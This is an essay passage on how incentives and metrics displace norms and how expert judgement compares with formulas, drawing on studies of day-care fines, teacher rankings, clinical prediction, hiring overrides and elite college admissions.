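Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, found that an incentive can displace a norm. Several day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness did not fall back to its earlier level. The fine was small, and a large one might well have worked. But an organisation that introduces a measure and later withdraws it may not get back the norms that the measure displaced.

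Norms are also hard to maintain in a contest for rank. A teacher who refuses to drill her class may lose little if nobody compares results. But if the school ranks its teachers, she falls behind those who drill, and the school may replace her with one of them.

### Judgement without a score

An organisation could give up measuring and ask experienced people to decide. Haig defends such judgement for creative work, where an expert may not know what she is looking for until she sees it. People who don't know how a judge will assess them may also put more effort into the work itself. But he describes pressure on such judgement in his own teaching. Weaker students want detailed marking criteria that limit his discretion. Administrators assess lecturers by student evaluations, which depend on the marks, so lecturers and students both gain from generous marking.

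Judgement often does badly even when nobody is trying to influence it. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or fixed rule, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts often did just as well, but they were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. In most of these settings, though, the people being assessed had little chance to learn the formula and game it, so the comparison is biased in favour of formulas.

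*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied fifteen firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers overrule it. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. If the managers had mostly been spotting good people whom the test had missed, their hires should have stayed longer. However, the study measured how long workers stayed, which is only part of what an employer wants, and the managers may have chosen people who were better at the job while they were there.

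Richer applicants can also gain when colleges rely on judgement. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (2023), Chetty, Deming and Friedman found that children from the richest 1 per cent of American families were more than twice as likely to attend one of 12 elite private colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. Much of the difference came from admissions, where colleges favoured children of alumni, recruited athletes and applicants rated highly for non-academic achievements. Apart from the athletes, these applicants did not have to win anything measurable, but their families could pay for activities and advice that impress admissions officers. Test scores predicted success after college better than the non-academic ratings did, although families can buy help with both.
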